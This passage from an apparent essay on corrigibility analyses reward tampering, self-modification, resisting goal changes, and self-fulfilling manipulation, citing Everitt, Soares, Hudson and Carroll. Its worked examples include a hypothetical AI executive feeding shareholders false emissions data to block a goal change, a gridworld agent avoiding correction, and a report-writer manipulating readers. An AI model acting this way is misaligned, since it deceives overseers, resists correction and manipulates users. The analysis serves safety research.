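After heads, this fix puts the chance of a press at 100% whichever object the AI makes, so the AI makes a paperclip. The fix is harder to accept when the AI helped cause the evidence. If people reach for the button because the AI has made too many paperclips, its past choices helped produce the state it now takes as given.

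### Why the agent may prefer not to update

Armstrong suggested a step-by-step rule of this sort in the comments on *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*. At each step, the AI takes account of everything that has happened, including its own past actions, but assumes that its current action is random. Once it has done something that might lead to a button press, it starts to take the button into account.

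Taylor liked using evidence this way but worried that the rule was not reflectively stable, meaning that an AI following it might want to rewrite itself to follow a different rule. At an early step, the AI treats the button's state as a draw from its current probabilities, independent of anything it will learn later. It would therefore consider it a mistake for its later self to revise those probabilities, and may prefer to become an agent that never revises them.

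In the report-writing example, suppose such an agent assigns a 20% chance to its reader being manipulated, so that the honest report is worth 7 points and the manipulative one 3. It knows that a complaint from the reader would raise that estimate to 70% and lead it to write the manipulative report. But it scores its plans as if something forced the reader's taste, so a complaint would be no evidence about that taste. By that scoring, switching reports after a complaint loses 4 points, and the agent would give up as many as 4 points to avoid switching.

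The result depends on when the agent rewrites itself. An agent that freezes its estimate at 20% stays honest, which its designers might welcome, but one that freezes it at 70% keeps manipulating readers long after their tastes have recovered. An agent that treated the complaint as evidence about a taste the reader already has would expect the update to help it, so it wouldn't have this reason to rewrite itself. The instability, like the trouble with the coin, comes from severing the link between the evaluator's state and the evidence about it. Taylor also looked for rules that would stop the AI from making more paperclips after a press in the ten-step game, but couldn't find a reflectively stable one.

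*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar problem for agents that are supposed to learn their goals. If such an agent can predict the effects of rewriting itself and judges them by its current goal, it will have an incentive to rewrite itself so that it no longer learns.

### Foreseeing a change of goal, or ignoring it

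Designers can discourage an agent from swapping its reward function for an easier one by having it evaluate future outcomes with its current reward function. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) point out that such an agent can either plan for the possibility that it will later follow a different reward function, or plan as if it will keep following its current one.

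The choice can be illustrated with a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the reward function. The agent can also step on tiles that change the reward for each object.

| Agent | Best behaviour by its own calculation | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
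| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Changes the settings so that both objects pay | Rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its present reward function and foresees changes | Avoids the user and the tiles | Rocks |
| Uses its present reward function and ignores changes | Passes the user and leaves the tiles alone | Diamonds |

The agent that foresees changes resists correction because a later self that wants diamonds would stop collecting rocks. When people decide on the correction, the agent can also resist by influencing what they believe. Suppose an AI chief executive's shareholders want it to maximise profit, but evidence emerges that the company is contributing to global warming, and they begin to want a compromise between profit and lower emissions. An executive that foresees the new goal has a reason to prevent the change, for example by giving the shareholders false emissions data or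 persuading them that global warming isn't real.

We can compare the kinds of executive using an example with invented numbers. A new factory costs 20 and will bring in 50, but only if the company still pursues only profit when the factory opens. There is an 80% chance that the shareholders will change the executive's goal before then, and if they do, the executive will abandon the project. The executive can spend another 5 to mislead the shareholders and cut that chance to 10%.

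| Plan | Value if the executive foresees the change | Value if it ignores the change |
|---|---|---|
| Don't build | 0 | 0 |
| Build | −10 | 30 |
| Build and mislead the shareholders | 20 | 25 |

The executive that foresees the change misleads the shareholders. The one that ignores it doesn't, because it sees no point in paying for the deception. But it builds a factory that will probably never open, and loses 10 on average. Hudson's method, which scores each action as if the AI had refused any change to its goal, would also value the factory at 30.

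Punishing the deception may not be enough. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues argue in *Corrigibility* (2015) that an agent with a reason to resist correction would respond to such a penalty by looking for unpenalized ways to change people's beliefs. They think a system that runs this search is dangerous even if it finds nothing, and would rather remove the reason to search.

An agent that ignores changes to its reward function has no such reason, but only under certain assumptions. Everitt and colleagues assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If other people could inspect the function, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. They also assume that the agent's present reward function scores states of the world, not later reward functions.

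Besides planning badly, an agent that doesn't care about changes to its goal won't guard against accidental ones. Everitt and colleagues therefore think the better choice depends on which matters more, protecting the reward function from accidents or letting the user change it. According to the 2016 paper on self-modification, an agent that overlooks the effects of rewriting itself is indifferent between harmless and ruinous changes, and may damage itself by accident.

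The same difficulty arises when an AI builds other agents. Soares and colleagues want it to build them only if they also obey shutdown commands, but an AI that is merely indifferent has no reason to insist on this. Hudson extends the corrigibility method with a penalty for creating agents that would resist correction, large enough to outweigh anything the AI could gain from them. The AI can also refuse changes to any agent it creates, so it loses nothing by building a correctable one. This version assumes that the designers already know which actions create agents that would resist.

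Everitt and colleagues suggest an agent that learns what its user wants through a process it can't bias, plans for what it may learn, and ignores possible changes to the learning process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can then replace that process without the agent resisting. But they assume the intended task is fixed. The shareholders' wishes change with their beliefs, and an agent rewarded for satisfying those wishes could gain by making them easier to satisfy.

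### Does repetition weaken the trap?

These works don't ask what repetition does to self-fulfilling manipulation, but we can extend the report-writing example to find out. Suppose the agent sees its reader's taste before writing each report. With probability s, the report moves the taste before the reader gives a score: the manipulative report (M) makes it manipulated and the honest one (H) makes it unmanipulated. Otherwise the taste stays as it was. If p is the agent's probability of writing M next, the imputed chance of a manipulated taste is

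sp, if the reader was unmanipulated when last seen

1 − s(1 − p), if the reader was manipulated when last seen

As before, M scores higher when this chance is above 60%. Setting p to 0 and then to 1 shows which reports can confirm themselves:

| Chance that one report moves the taste | Stable choice with an unmanipulated reader | Stable choice with a manipulated reader |
|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | H | M |
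| Between 40% and 60% | H | H or M |
| Above 60% | H or M | H or M |

The original example, in which every report changes its reader's taste, belongs in the bottom row. Seeing the reader's taste doesn't help there, because the agent expects the next report to change it anyway. If each report has only a small effect, the agent can't justify manipulating an unmanipulated reader by expecting the reader's taste to change. But manipulation also becomes harder to stop once a reader's taste has changed, because the agent can't justify stopping by expecting the taste to change back.

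Accidents will eventually move readers from one group to the other. If each report has a 10% chance of moving the reader's taste and the agent writes the wrong report 5% of the time, a reader's taste flips about once in 200 reports. The agent then caters to the new taste until another accident reverses it. Over thousands of reports, each reader spends about half the time manipulated, however honest the agent was at the start. If other people are also manipulating the readers, that share will be higher.

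An ordinary maximiser's best choice also depends on how many reports it has left. Suppose each report changes its reader completely, but only after the reader has scored it. An honest report to a manipulated reader then earns 3 points instead of 7, but it undoes the manipulation, so every later report earns 1 point more. The agent gains overall from this if it has at least six reports left to write. But if a manipulated reader gives M a 10, the same agent would manipulate an unmanipulated reader whenever it had at least five reports left.

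Carroll and colleagues found that planning further ahead can increase or reduce a system's incentive to influence people. It gives the system time to carry out slower kinds of influence and benefit from them, but it can also reveal their drawbacks. In one of their examples, clickbait raises a user's engagement now and erodes the user's trust later. A recommender that looks one step ahead always shows clickbait, while one that plans further ahead doesn't.

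A given-state agent that chooses each report separately ignores these later effects, so it won't give up 4 points to win back a reader it has already manipulated, no matter how many reports remain.
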